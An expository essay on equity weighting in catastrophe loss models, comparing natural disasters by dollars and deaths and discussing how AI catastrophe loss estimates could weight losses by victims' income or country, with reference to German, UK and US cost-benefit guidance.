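# Equity Weighting and the Distribution of AI Catastrophe Losses Across People and Countries

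## What a single loss total counts and what it leaves out

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation of rare and destructive events, such as hurricanes, earthquakes and cyberattacks. It estimates how much an event could destroy and how likely losses of each size are. Insurers have used such models for natural disasters for decades. Researchers have started to adapt them to artificial intelligence, to model events such as AI-assisted biological attacks, power grid failures and AI systems acting outside human control.

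Such a model mainly produces a single total of losses. A dollar of damage usually adds one dollar to that total, whether a banker or a farm labourer loses it. With equity weighting, the analyst multiplies each person's or country's monetary loss by a number, usually higher for the poor, before adding it to the rest. The case for doing so with AI catastrophes depends partly on how much the unweighted total leaves out. Natural disasters show this best, because their losses have already happened.

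### Dollars and deaths rank disasters differently

Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf coast of the United States in August 2005. Knabb, Rhome and Brown (2023), in *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Katrina*, put the damage at $125 billion in 2005 dollars, with a 90% confidence interval from $97.4 billion to $145.5 billion. They count 1,392 deaths. (The original versions of their report had more than 1,800; medical logs of the victims brought the number down.)

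The earthquake that hit Haiti in January 2010 looks much smaller by the same monetary measure. The Government of Haiti's *Haiti Earthquake PDNA* (2010), a damage assessment that drew on some 200 national and international experts, estimated damage and lost output at $7.8 billion and reported more than 220,000 deaths. The earthquake killed roughly 158 times as many people as Katrina, although Katrina's monetary losses were 16 times as large.

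The Haitian death toll is in serious dispute. Doocy, Cherewick and Kirsch (2013), in *Mortality following the Haitian earthquake of 2010*, surveyed about 1,200 households in Port-au-Prince a year after the earthquake and extrapolated to between 49,033 and 86,555 deaths, though their sample could not include households in which everyone had died. Another survey they cite estimated about 112,000. The Haitian government at one point gave a figure of 316,000 dead and missing. *Uncovering the 2010 Haiti earthquake death toll* (2013) compared damage reports with burial figures and concluded that this was a significant overestimate. The dispute does not justify the dollar ranking, because even 49,033 deaths would be 35 times Katrina's toll.

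Haiti's total was small partly because the victims were poor. About 67% of Haitians had been living on less than $2 a day, and the assessors valued damage at the cost of replacing what had been there to the same standard. Housing damage, including household goods, came to about $2.3 billion across some 313,000 destroyed or damaged homes, or around $7,400 a home. Yet the country's total loss equaled 120% of its GDP, according to GFDRR's *Haiti 2010 PDNA*, a summary from the World Bank's disaster-reduction facility.

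Two more recent disasters, from early 2025, show the same pattern. The Eaton and Palisades fires in Los Angeles caused $53 billion to $65 billion of economic loss, according to the *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) from the catastrophe-modelling firm Verisk. They killed 31 people, according to the County of Los Angeles Fire Department's *Eaton and Palisades Wildfires One-Year Remembrance* (2026). The Myanmar earthquake two months later cost about $12 billion on Verisk's figures and killed nearly 3,800 people, as The Irrawaddy's *March Quake to Drive 2.5% Drop in Myanmar GDP, Says World Bank* (2025) reported. The gap in losses is proportionally wider when only insured losses are counted, because insurance covered 65% to 70% of the Los Angeles loss, or at least $34 billion, and less than $100 million of Myanmar's.

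### How a model gets from a storm to a sum

A catastrophe model starts with the hazard, a set of simulated storms or earthquakes, each with a frequency, strength and location. It also needs the exposure, a list of the buildings, people or businesses that the hazard could affect. Physical vulnerability, the share of an exposed asset or population lost when the hazard strikes, connects the two. The Financial Protection Forum (2025), a platform for specialists in disaster finance, describes it as a relationship between the severity of the hazard and the damage. Models for insurers also include policy terms such as deductibles and limits.

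Suppose a simulated flood puts a metre of water into a house that would cost $200,000 to rebuild, and houses of that type lose 30% of their value at that depth. The loss is $60,000. The software repeats the calculation for every house and every event. Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) stresses that the result is not a forecast, because each of the tens or hundreds of thousands of events is only plausible.

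CLIMADA, an open-source framework that ISIMIP (2022), a climate-impact modelling network, covered in a workshop, has a compact way of writing this down. For event i and place j:

xᵢⱼ = vⱼ × fⱼ(hᵢⱼ)

Here vⱼ is the value exposed at place j, hᵢⱼ is the intensity of event i there, and fⱼ is the place's physical vulnerability. The losses xᵢⱼ form a table with a row for each event and a column for each place. The sum of row i is the event's total loss, Lᵢ.

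Two standard outputs follow from these totals. To get the average annual loss, modellers multiply each Lᵢ by the yearly frequency of its event and add the results. This is the average loss per year over a very long run of years. The exceedance probability curve gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed any given amount. Modellers often restate that chance as a return period. A 20-year loss, for example, has a 5% chance of being exceeded this year, as Verisk's *Modeling Natural and Man-Made Catastrophe* explains. For insured property worldwide, Verisk's 2026 report estimates an average annual loss of $171 billion, a 1% chance of losses above $477 billion in a year, and a 0.4% chance of losses above $606 billion.

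This calculation never includes some information about the victims, and it discards their location when it totals the losses. According to Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation of an open-source modelling platform, an insurer enters each building's occupancy type, age, construction material, height and replacement cost, along with the policy terms. That list doesn't include the occupants' income or savings. Each column of the table is a location, so at that stage an analyst could still match the losses to census data. The software then adds up each event's row, sorts the totals from largest to smallest, and draws the curve from those totals alone.

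A storm that destroys 1,000 houses worth $500,000 each and a storm that destroys 50,000 houses worth $10,000 each both enter the curve as $500 million. If the storms are equally frequent, swapping one for the other changes neither the curve nor the average annual loss. An analyst who wants to use equity weights therefore has to apply them to the separate losses xᵢⱼ before adding them up. Economists who defend the plain sum usually appeal to the Kaldor–Hicks test, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

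A loss total can be broken down by region, as Verisk does. North America accounts for $124 billion of the $171 billion, Asia for $10 billion and Latin America for $7 billion, while Africa is not listed separately. But these are insured losses, and insurance covers about 53% of the economic loss in North America compared with 14% in Asia. When Verisk scales up to all economic losses, Asia's share of the total rises from about 6% to about 16%. A total of insured losses is therefore already weighted, because it counts every uninsured dollar as zero. That suits an insurer setting aside capital, but it is an odd basis for deciding which disasters are worst.

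### What AI loss models produce

Catastrophe modelling for AI is at a much earlier stage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists it among eight components of an AI insurance system that the industry has yet to build. So far, most of the work consists of frameworks and proposals.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, supply a mathematical one. They borrow a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process, and write the total loss up to time t as

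X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes that have occurred by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them, a single non-negative number. For illustration, if catastrophes occurred once every 20 years on average and cost an average of $200 billion each, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. The paper also gives a more general version, with a separate process for each category of catastrophe and a steady trend and random noise alongside the sudden jumps, but the size of each jump is still a single number.

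Their main worry is that nobody can assign probabilities to disasters nobody has imagined. They propose that an agency write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and losses of each. In one story, a terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars on a winter weekday morning. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down.

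In a story that specific, the lines, the boroughs and the hour would let an analyst estimate the riders' incomes, and perhaps how many of them have health insurance. That information disappears when the underwriters reply with only a probability and a loss, much as it does in the hurricane model when the software adds along the row. The mathematics would also allow Z to be a list of losses, one for each income group or country, without changing the rate at which catastrophes arrive. The underwriters would have more work, because they would have to estimate every entry in the list.

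*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that the US government should run an exercise on AI disasters modelled on the "data call" of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Each year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. In an earlier exercise, the estimated cost of an attack on nuclear power plants was more than $240 billion. The whole program costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

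In this exercise, insurers divide their estimated losses into six categories based on who pays, including the amount within the insurer's deductible, the insurer's share above it, and the amount the federal government would have to cover. An uninsured street vendor's loss of a month's income would be hard to place in any of the six. US commercial insurers would also have little reason to price damage to uninsured people abroad, even though the essay warns that AI catastrophes might be global.

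Commercial work also starts from the insurance contract. CyberCube's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, from a firm that models cyber risk for insurers, sorts AI incidents into six families, such as supply-chain failures and adversarial exploitation, and maps them to lines of insurance such as cyber, crime and product liability. In the AI safety literature, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots 12 scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems, using economic impact, on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100, as the proxy for severity. With this proxy, a scenario that ruins many poor people can rank below one that slightly disrupts a rich economy.

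Where the works described here break down losses, they do so by payer, line of insurance or type of event, and never by the victims' income or country. These are only a few works in a young field, and a model that reports AI losses by income or country may well exist.

### What a dollar and a death are worth

The usual argument for weighting begins with utility, a person's well-being expressed as a number. An extra dollar adds less utility the richer a person is, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A common textbook formula sets utility equal to the natural logarithm of annual income. Under this formula, losing $1,000 lowers the utility of a person on $50,000 by about 0.02 and that of a person on $2,000 by about 0.69, or 34 times as much. This ratio is larger than the 25-fold difference in incomes because each further dollar lost lowers utility more as the poorer person's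 income shrinks.

How fast the value of a dollar falls with income is a separate choice, and the Greek letter eta (η) stands for it. The value of one extra dollar at income y is proportional to y^(−η). Compare people on $20,000 and $40,000:

- at η = 0, a dollar is worth the same to both;
- at η = 1, which is the logarithmic case, it is worth twice as much to the poorer person;
- at η = 2, it is worth four times as much.

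If one person earns 20 times as much as another, a dollar lost by the poorer person counts 20 times as much when η = 1 and 400 times as much when η = 2. The result therefore depends heavily on η, which can't be found in a damage report. Equity weights are based on ratios of this kind, with a dollar at some reference income given a weight of one.

Deaths are converted to money differently, using the value of a statistical life (VSL). This is the amount people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million to avoid one expected death, so the VSL is $5 million. The VSL describes trade-offs over small risks, not a price at which anyone would agree to die.

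If each death in the opening comparison is valued at a VSL of $5 million, Katrina's total rises from $125 billion to about $132 billion and Haiti's from $7.8 billion to about $1.1 trillion. Even with the lowest survey estimate of Haitian deaths, Haiti's total would be $253 billion. Haiti's total exceeds Katrina's if the VSL is above about $540,000, or about $2.5 million on that lowest estimate (ignoring inflation between 2005 and 2010). These totals use the same VSL in both countries. Haitians could not have paid what Americans pay to avoid a risk, so an analyst who set each country's VSL by willingness to pay could still find a larger total for Katrina.

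### Physical and social vulnerability

Catastrophe modellers use "vulnerability" more narrowly than most people do, which causes confusion. They mean physical vulnerability, which is how much the hazard destroys. In the survey by Doocy and colleagues, 33 of every 1,000 Haitians who lived in multistorey buildings died, compared with 19 of every 1,000 in single-storey ones. A modeller would include that difference directly in the function f.

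Social vulnerability is how much worse people fare after a given loss because of poverty, poor health care, lack of savings or weak public support. The same survey has some evidence of it. A year after the earthquake, 23% of people still living in camps came from households that had owned their home with title to the land, compared with 53% of people in ordinary neighbourhoods. For households with any higher education, the figures were 9% in the camps and 30% in the neighbourhoods. Doocy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that poorer households were more likely to be displaced.

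In the World Bank working paper *Economic Resilience*, Hallegatte (2014) argues that the value of destroyed assets is not a sufficient measure of what a disaster does to people. If two families each suffer $10,000 of damage to their homes, the one with savings, insurance and government aid is hurt less than the one that has to borrow or go without. The speed of rebuilding matters too, since losing a home for three months is much less harmful than losing it for five years, even though the replacement cost is the same. The World Bank's *Earthquake Compounds Myanmar's Economic Challenges* (2025) estimated direct damage at $11 billion. Simulations indicated that the earthquake could also push another 2.8% of the population into poverty, a figure that cannot be calculated from the damage estimate.

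Replacement cost can understate even the purely economic loss. Hallegatte's example is a city with a million cars. If only the least-used car is destroyed, the loss is about the price of a new car. A disaster that destroys many cars also destroys some that people depend on every day, whose services are worth more than their price. Similarly, when a large share of houses is destroyed, a displaced family may find nothing to rent at any price. This matters more in catastrophe modelling, which deals with large shocks, than it would for ordinary accidents.

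Disaster deaths also vary with income. Natural disasters killed about 2.3 million people between 1980 and 2011, and Hallegatte reports that almost half of those deaths occurred in low-income countries and 5% in high-income ones. Weak buildings and weak hospitals each explain some of that difference, so the two kinds of vulnerability are not always easy to separate. They would be even harder to separate in an AI-assisted epidemic, because poor health care would both raise the share of infected people who die and worsen life for the survivors.

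There are several main proposals for how a loss total should handle the distribution of losses. It could count every dollar the same, weight monetary losses by income, value deaths equally or unequally across countries, model the fall in people's well-being directly, or give extra weight to the worst off or to concentrated harm.

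## Counting every dollar the same

Economists who add up gains and losses without weights rarely deny that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. In *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2008), Arnold Harberger, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, expects nearly everyone to agree on that. He has opposed weights since the 1970s, partly because he thinks economists should stick to what they can measure. In his view, they can estimate and add up what people would pay for a benefit or accept for bearing a cost, but they can't measure how much a society should care about who gets what. He thinks they should report, for example, that a farm policy wastes $800 million, and leave it to "the authorities" to judge whether its other effects are worth that much.

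Harberger is willing to put a price on a life. Without one, a government might spend $10 million to save a life by straightening a road, while ignoring stop signs that would save one for $1 million. He objects to values that could be several times too high or too low, and compares them to telling a pregnant woman that her child will grow to between three and seven feet. Equity weights are at least that uncertain, because they change so much with the choice of η. According to the OECD's *Distribution and cost-benefit analysis*, there is no easy answer to what value the weights should take.

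### The compensation test

The standard justification for the plain sum is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which goes back to a 1939 proposal by the economist Nicholas Kaldor. A policy passes if the winners could compensate every loser in full and still be better off. To apply the test, analysts estimate how much money would cancel out the policy's effect on each person. If a winner would give up $11 and a loser would need $9, the sum is $2 and the policy passes. Analysts don't have to judge whether the winner's well-being rises by more than the loser's falls.

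This test counts the losses a safeguard would prevent among the safeguard's benefits, and a catastrophe model's total is used to measure those losses. But modellers record replacement cost, whereas the test requires the amount that would leave the victims as well off as before. For families without savings, that amount can be higher. An analyst applying the test strictly would therefore count some poor victims' losses at more than replacement cost, even before using any equity weights.

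### Redistributing through taxes instead

The test doesn't show why losers should accept a policy when nobody actually compensates them. Harberger answered in 1978 that governments can help poor people more cheaply with cash than by distorting their own decisions about safety, pollution or roads. The law professors Louis Kaplow, Steven Shavell and David Weisbach later developed this argument.

Hemel (2025), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, examines the argument using a society of two people, one who earns $100,000 and one who earns nothing. A pollution rule costs the first person $9 and gives the second $11. The reasoning then goes like this:

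1. The rule slightly reduces the reward for earning money. Someone who goes from earning nothing to earning $100,000 now loses $20 along the way, just as they would under an extra income tax of 0.02%.
2. An actual tax of 0.02%, with the proceeds going to the poor, would discourage work about as much. So the rule has no advantage over the tax on that score.
3. If a rule fails the unweighted test, it also takes more from the losers than it gives the winners. Cash avoids this extra waste, apart from the cost of administration.
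4. The government should therefore choose the rules with the largest unweighted net benefit, and use taxes and cash payments to reach the distribution it wants.

Because the pollution rule passes the unweighted test, the government could reverse the rule's redistribution and leave both people better off. If it collected $11 from the second person and paid $9 to the first, the reward for earning $100,000 would be the same as before the rule, and the two people could share the remaining $2.

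An example from Harberger, adapted here to AI, shows how weights can lead to the wrong choice. A safeguard would cost the well-off users of an AI system $1,000 million and would be worth $500 million to poor households. Without weights, it fails by $500 million. If the analyst multiplies the poor households' dollars by 1.5 and the users' dollars by 0.5, it passes by $250 million. But the government could instead tax the users $800 million and give the money to the same households. Even if a third of it were lost to administration and discouraged work, the households would receive about $533 million, and both groups would be better off than with the safeguard.

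| Option ($ million) | Well-off users | Poor households | Unweighted sum | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | −1,000 | +500 | −500 | +250 |
| Tax and cash payment | −800 | +533 | −267 | +400 |

Both groups prefer the transfer, and it has the higher weighted sum. The analyst made a mistake by comparing the safeguard only with doing nothing.

This argument applies less widely the more money a transfer loses on the way. If a share s is lost, delivering one dollar costs 1/(1 − s) dollars. With a third lost, that is $1.50, so a safeguard that costs the rich more than $1.50 for each dollar of benefit to the poor is worse than a transfer, however high the weights. The limit rises to $10 if nine-tenths is lost, and there is no limit if no transfer is possible. Hendren (2020) similarly concludes that when taxes affect behaviour, measuring efficiency itself requires weights, equal to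 what it costs the government to provide an extra dollar at each income level. On Harberger's figures, this middle position would justify a ratio of about 1.5 between the weights for poor and rich, whereas η = 1 would give a ratio of 25 between people on $2,000 and $50,000.

Catastrophes also complicate the comparison with cash. A 1% chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million, but if the disaster happened, $533 million paid out beforehand would cover only about 1% of the damage. Households without insurance might well prefer the safeguard. A defender of unweighted totals can reply that the analyst should value the safeguard at what households would pay for it, which may be more than the expected loss, or that the government should give them insurance instead of cash. Both replies are reasonable, but a catastrophe model adds up expected damage without accounting for either.

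*On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980) summarises another of Harberger's complaints, that weights can lead to marginal tax rates that fall as income rises, which the public considers unfair. This happens because a higher rate in the lowest bracket also collects money from everyone above it, while a higher rate in the top bracket collects only from the rich. This is a problem for using weights to design an income tax, but it has little bearing on how to add up disaster losses.

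### Dollars that someone has to pay

A simpler, practical reason to use unweighted totals is that insurers need to know how much they will owe. If a catastrophe produces $1 billion of valid claims from a poor region, the insurer owes $1 billion, and multiplying that by three would lead it to hold too much capital. The same applies to a treasury that has promised to cover losses above some level, though other users of a model may have different needs.

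Weights also give officials another way to get the answer they want. Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, report that the US government's social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, was $42 under President Obama, $7 or less in President Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden. Much of the movement came from changes in the discount rate, which determines how much future losses count. Hemel expects the same instability from equity weights, with liberal administrations adopting redistributive rules and conservative ones rescinding them. Adler (2021), in *Factoring Equity into Benefit-Cost Analysis*, supports weighting but agrees that civil servants shouldn't choose the weights, because the choice depends on contested values. Leaving out equity weights doesn't solve the problem, however, since the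 official carbon figures moved this much without them.

Unweighted totals are easier to compare with other work. In *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026) drew on a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon and found equity weights in fewer than 5% of papers from 2020 to 2025. If a study of AI losses published only a weighted total, few climate estimates would be comparable. But unweighted totals can still differ for reasons unrelated to the damage, such as the choice of discount rate. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite a mean estimate of $80 a tonne at a discount rate of 3% and $308 at 1.5%.

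### Whether analysts can do the weighting

The US government's guidance on regulatory analysis allowed agencies to use weights from 2023 until the Trump administration rescinded it in 2025. In that period, 15 former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and former editors of its journal warned the White House that agencies mostly lacked the experience and tools to use weights. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) is a reply by Dan Acland, a Berkeley researcher who worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the government's official journal.

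Acland's method needs a sample of people who resemble those a policy would affect, with data on each person's income and a measure proportional to their gain or loss. The analyst multiplies each person's measure by that person's weight, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the unweighted measures. The analyst then multiplies the agency's existing estimate by this ratio. For a rule on heat at work, Acland combined census survey data with data on occupations and weather, and had ChatGPT write the code to download several thousand weather files.

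Weighting raised the heat rule's ratio of benefits to costs only from 1.18 to 1.29, because the workers the rule protected were not especially poor. It raised the ratio for a rule increasing pay in Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children, from 0.624, a clear failure, to 1.015. The Head Start result looks fragile. Acland gives a weight of 0.713 for Head Start teachers, and multiplying the unweighted benefit of $1.18 billion by that weight yields $841 million, for a ratio of about 0.87. Acland also calculated a weight for other Head Start staff, which may explain the difference. In a third case, a rule on talc in cosmetics, the weight was 1.397 on consumers' benefits and 1.957 on their costs, so weighting could count against a rule that narrowly passes without it.

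These cases show that the work is feasible for US policies, where good household surveys exist. A global model of AI losses would be harder. To stop the poorest from dominating the result, Acland caps the weight at 5 for incomes below about $14,000 and sets a floor of 0.2 for incomes above about $140,000. About 85% of US households fall between those incomes. Worldwide, the same cap would give a farmer on $1,000 a year the same weight as an American on $14,000, which would leave out much of the inequality that motivates weighting.

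Hemel's main criticism is that even a well-executed weighted sum leaves out the cost of discouraging work. Suppose the pollution rule costs the rich person $16 and gives the poor person $4, and that their incomes after taxes and benefits are $80,000 and $20,000. At η = 1.4, the value in the 2023 guidance, the rich person's dollar counts for 0.144 of the poor person's, so the weighted sum is 4 − 16 × 0.144, or about +1.7. But the rule also leads the rich person to earn $10 less, so the government loses $4 in tax and each person loses $2 in public benefits. With the lost benefits included, the sum is 2 − 18 × 0.144, or about −0.6, and the rule fails.

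Hemel does not conclude that the plain sum is always best, because it also leaves out the cost of lost tax revenue. The original rule passed by $2, but society ends up $2 poorer once that cost is counted. Hemel thinks analysts should count both the benefits and the costs of redistribution, or neither.

The criticism also has less force for catastrophe losses that fall abroad. People work less when earning more would make them lose a benefit. Hemel's own counterexample is a rule requiring more legroom on planes, which would favour tall people, who earn more on average, but nobody can grow taller to get the benefit. Similarly, a safeguard that mostly protects people in a poor country gives an individual there almost no reason to earn less, so weighting by a country's average income would largely avoid the problem.

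### A test that can contradict itself

Critics have attacked the Kaldor–Hicks test itself for almost as long as it has existed. *Benefit–Cost Analysis and Distributional Weights* (2016) traces the criticism to the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the test. Suppose Ann and Bob would each rather have one loaf of bread and one bottle of milk than two of either. In the first situation, Ann has two loaves and Bob has one bottle. In the second, Ann has one loaf and Bob has two bottles.

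Moving from the first situation to the second passes the test, because Bob could give Ann a bottle. Ann would then have a loaf and a bottle, which she prefers to two loaves, and Bob would still have the one bottle he started with. Moving back also passes, because Ann could give Bob a loaf. By this test, each situation is an improvement on the other.

One fix is to require that a change pass the test and its reversal fail it. In 1955 Terence Gorman showed that this rule can still rank three situations in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The usual reply is that such reversals need large price shifts, and most policies cause only small ones. That reply is fair for a rule about legroom but weaker for AI catastrophes, which could change the price of food, medicine or labour across a whole economy. A modeller can still rank scenarios consistently by valuing all losses at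 today's prices, but the Kaldor–Hicks test then doesn't guarantee that the scenario with the smaller total is better.

The economist Amartya Sen made a simpler objection. If the winners compensate the losers, some people are better off and nobody is worse off, so the policy is plainly an improvement and the test is redundant. If they don't, the losers are worse off, and the fact that the winners could have compensated them gives them no reason to accept the policy.

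Defenders of counting every dollar the same usually answer that people who lose from one policy will gain from others, so a government that always picks the largest total will leave nearly everyone ahead in the long run. This argument is strongest when there are many small policies with unrelated winners and losers. It fails for a person killed by an AI-assisted epidemic, or a family ruined by one. Defenders could reply that people should be compensated in advance for bearing the risk, much as dangerous jobs pay more, but that requires someone to actually pay the compensation.

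### Transfers that may never happen

Within a country, a government could make the transfers that the tax argument relies on. Hemel reviews evidence on whether US states adjust their budgets when other decisions redistribute money. After Congress required states to spend more on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor people, states cut other welfare spending by about 40 cents for each extra dollar. One study found that when courts ordered states to give more money to schools in poorer districts, states offset about a third of the increase with cuts elsewhere, but another study found no such cuts.

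The evidence suggests that states offset some redistribution, but not all of it. A full offset would make weights pointless, because politicians would undo any redistribution the weights caused, while no offset would leave poor people with all the losses an unweighted decision imposed on them. Hemel suggests that analysts could assume an offset of 40% and then try other values. These studies all concern large changes in US state budgets, so they are an unreliable guide to what would happen after a decision about AI safety.

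The tax argument is much weaker between countries, because no world government can tax the winners in one country to pay the losers in another. The best reply is that a rich country that wants to help poor foreigners can send them money itself. Instead of adopting a safeguard that costs $1,000 million and helps them by $500 million, it can send them $800 million in cash. But rich countries' official aid is well under 1% of their national income, and rejecting a safeguard doesn't increase it. Much of the money saved would stay with AI companies and their customers. Even if aid did rise, it might go to people other than those facing the risk.

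### Compensation after an AI catastrophe

Liability law is the most direct way to make those responsible for an AI disaster pay its victims, but it can't fully compensate them when the damage exceeds the company's assets. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, victims can recover at most 5% of their losses, and probably less, because the disaster would also destroy much of the developer's value. Such a company has less reason to prevent losses it couldn't pay for. Insurance could add to the money available, but judging by GovAI's list of missing components, much of the necessary system doesn't exist yet.

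Victims face another obstacle when the company responsible is foreign. In 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. A US judge sent the victims' claims to the Indian courts, and in 1989 the company settled for $470 million, less than a sixth of the more than $3 billion the Indian government had sought. Union Carbide was solvent, and nobody doubted where the gas had come from. Victims of an AI system might first have to prove which company's model caused the harm and establish in which country they could sue.

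The victims' own government could pay instead, but only if enough of its economy survives. The 2010 earthquake cost Haiti more than a year's GDP and left its government little to tax. Governments could require AI developers to pay in advance into a fund from which victims in any country could claim, so that money would be available even if the developer became insolvent or the victims' economy collapsed. An unweighted total would be the right basis for setting the fund's size, because the fund would pay claims in ordinary dollars.

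## Weighting monetary losses by income

Equity weights are the usual way to estimate how badly a disaster hurts people, which is different from how many dollars a fund would owe in claims. Economists developed the method largely for climate change, because carbon dioxide emitted by a rich country also does damage in poor ones. Germany, Britain and the United States have all included it in official guidance, though the United States has since withdrawn it.

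### Deriving the weight

Suppose that what matters is the sum of everyone's utility. A standard formula for the utility of a person with income y is

U(y) = y^(1−η) / (1 − η)

with the natural logarithm of y taking its place when η = 1. The slope of this curve, which is the utility of one more dollar, is y^(−η). A small loss of x dollars therefore lowers a person's utility by about x × y^(−η).

Nobody can compare units of utility with a budget, so the analyst converts them back into money. Dividing by the utility of a dollar to someone on the reference income, y*, gives

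weighted loss = x × (y / y*)^(−η)

The second factor is the equity weight. A weighted loss of $1 million lowers total utility as much as taking $1 million in small amounts from people with the reference income would.

| Victim's income, as a share of the reference income | Weight at η = 1 | Weight at η = 1.4 | Weight at η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2 | 2.6 | 4 |
| One third | 3 | 4.7 | 9 |
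| One tenth | 10 | 25 | 100 |

People above the reference income get weights below one. At twice the reference income, the weight is 0.5, 0.38 or 0.25.

At η = 1, a loss counts in proportion to the share of income it takes. In an example from Zito Guerriero and colleagues, $10 of damage to someone who consumes $100 a year counts the same as $1,000 of damage to someone who consumes $10,000. At higher values of η, the poorer person's loss counts for more than the richer person's.

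The formula is accurate only when the loss is small compared with the victim's income, and it understates the harm to people who lose much of what they have.

### Choosing the reference income

Suppose a safeguard costs people on $60,000 a year a total of $300 million and prevents $100 million of losses among people on $6,000. Without weights, it fails a cost-benefit test. With η = 1 and a reference income of $60,000, the cost stays at $300 million and the prevented losses count as $1,000 million, so the benefits are 3.3 times the cost. If the analyst uses $6,000 as the reference income instead, the prevented losses stay at $100 million and the cost shrinks to $30 million. The ratio is still 3.3, but the net benefit falls from $700 million to $70 million.

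Changing the reference income from a to b multiplies every weight by (b/a)^η. This scales all the totals by the same factor, like switching from miles to kilometres, so it can't change which of two scenarios is worse or whether a safeguard passes.

An analyst who weighted the prevented losses with the $6,000 reference but left the cost unweighted at $300 million would wrongly reject the safeguard, because unweighted costs are correct only if the people who pay them have the reference income. An American agency that compares worldwide damage with costs to Americans should therefore use an American income as the reference. The weighted damage will then look enormous to anyone who reads it as ordinary dollars, so the reference income needs to be printed beside any weighted total.

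### From academic papers to government manuals

Christian Azar and Thomas Sterner applied this reasoning to climate damage in a 1996 paper on discounting and distribution. They used logarithmic utility, so a loss of 1% of income counted the same in rich and poor regions. A year later, Samuel Fankhauser, Richard Tol and David Pearce set out a more general version, in which the weight depends on both the utility function and the rule for combining people's utilities. In 2009 David Anthoff, Cameron Hepburn and Tol found that their estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide differed by a factor of about 100 depending on which region's income they used as the reference.

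Germany's Federal Environment Agency has recommended equity weights since 2007. The current edition of its manual, *Handbuch Umweltkosten* (Eser, Matthey and Bünger, 2025), puts the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025 at €990 if the well-being of future generations counts as much as that of people today, and at €345 if future well-being counts 1% less for each year of delay. A loss in a country with a tenth of Germany's average income gets ten times the weight of the same loss in Germany, which corresponds to η = 1. These figures value damage everywhere as though the whole world had German incomes, and they ignore differences in income within Germany.

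Eser and colleagues defend weighting against the compensation test. They write that weighting would be unnecessary if polluters promptly compensated their victims, but that this is unrealistic between regions or generations. They add that people in poorer countries often suffer more from comparable damage because they lack insurance and government aid. The weight depends only on income, so it doesn't capture this additional suffering.

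The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) is the manual officials use to assess public spending and regulation. It sets a group's weight at the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, with incomes adjusted for household size and make-up. A group on half the national median gets a weight of about 2.5. Officials who apply weights must also show the unweighted figures. The manual defines social value as value to UK residents, so the weights deal with inequality within Britain and wouldn't help an official compare a British loss with a Bangladeshi one.

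The US guidance that allowed weights was the White House's Circular A-4. Officials proposed weights in April 2023 and kept them in the final text that November, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The circular used the formula above, with the US median as the reference income and η = 1.4. Weighting was optional, but an agency that chose it had to weight all costs and benefits in the same way.

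The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that President Trump revoked the executive order under which officials had revised the circular. His administration withdrew the revised circular in 2025. Circular A-94, a companion document on federal programmes, contained the same weighting formula. The White House budget director revoked that version on 8 April 2025 and reinstated the 1992 one (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

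### An eightfold rise in the cost of carbon

Before the withdrawal, Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated how the American formula would change the SCC in *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*. They used GIVE, an open-source model that projects economic growth, emissions and warming, and puts a price on four kinds of damage: lost farm output, deaths from heat, energy use in buildings and sea-level rise. GIVE is one of three models behind the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of $190 a tonne, and on its own gives $185. They calculated a weight for each country, relative to US incomes.

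With η = 1.4, the weighted SCC was more than $1,300 a tonne when future well-being counted 0.1% less for each year of delay, and about $400 when it counted 1.5% less. Some of the gap between these figures and $185 comes from discounting, so the model was also run with and without weights, with everything else held fixed. Weighting alone raised the SCC nearly 8-fold at η = 1.4, roughly 4-fold to 10-fold for η between 1 and 1.5, and more than 25-fold at η = 2. The discount on future well-being made almost no difference to these ratios.

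The increase is so large because the median American income is above roughly the 90th percentile of incomes worldwide, so nearly everyone outside the United States gets a weight above one. When a policy affects only Americans, about half of them get weights above one and half below, and the effects partly cancel. That helps explain why weighting made so little difference to the US rule on heat at work.

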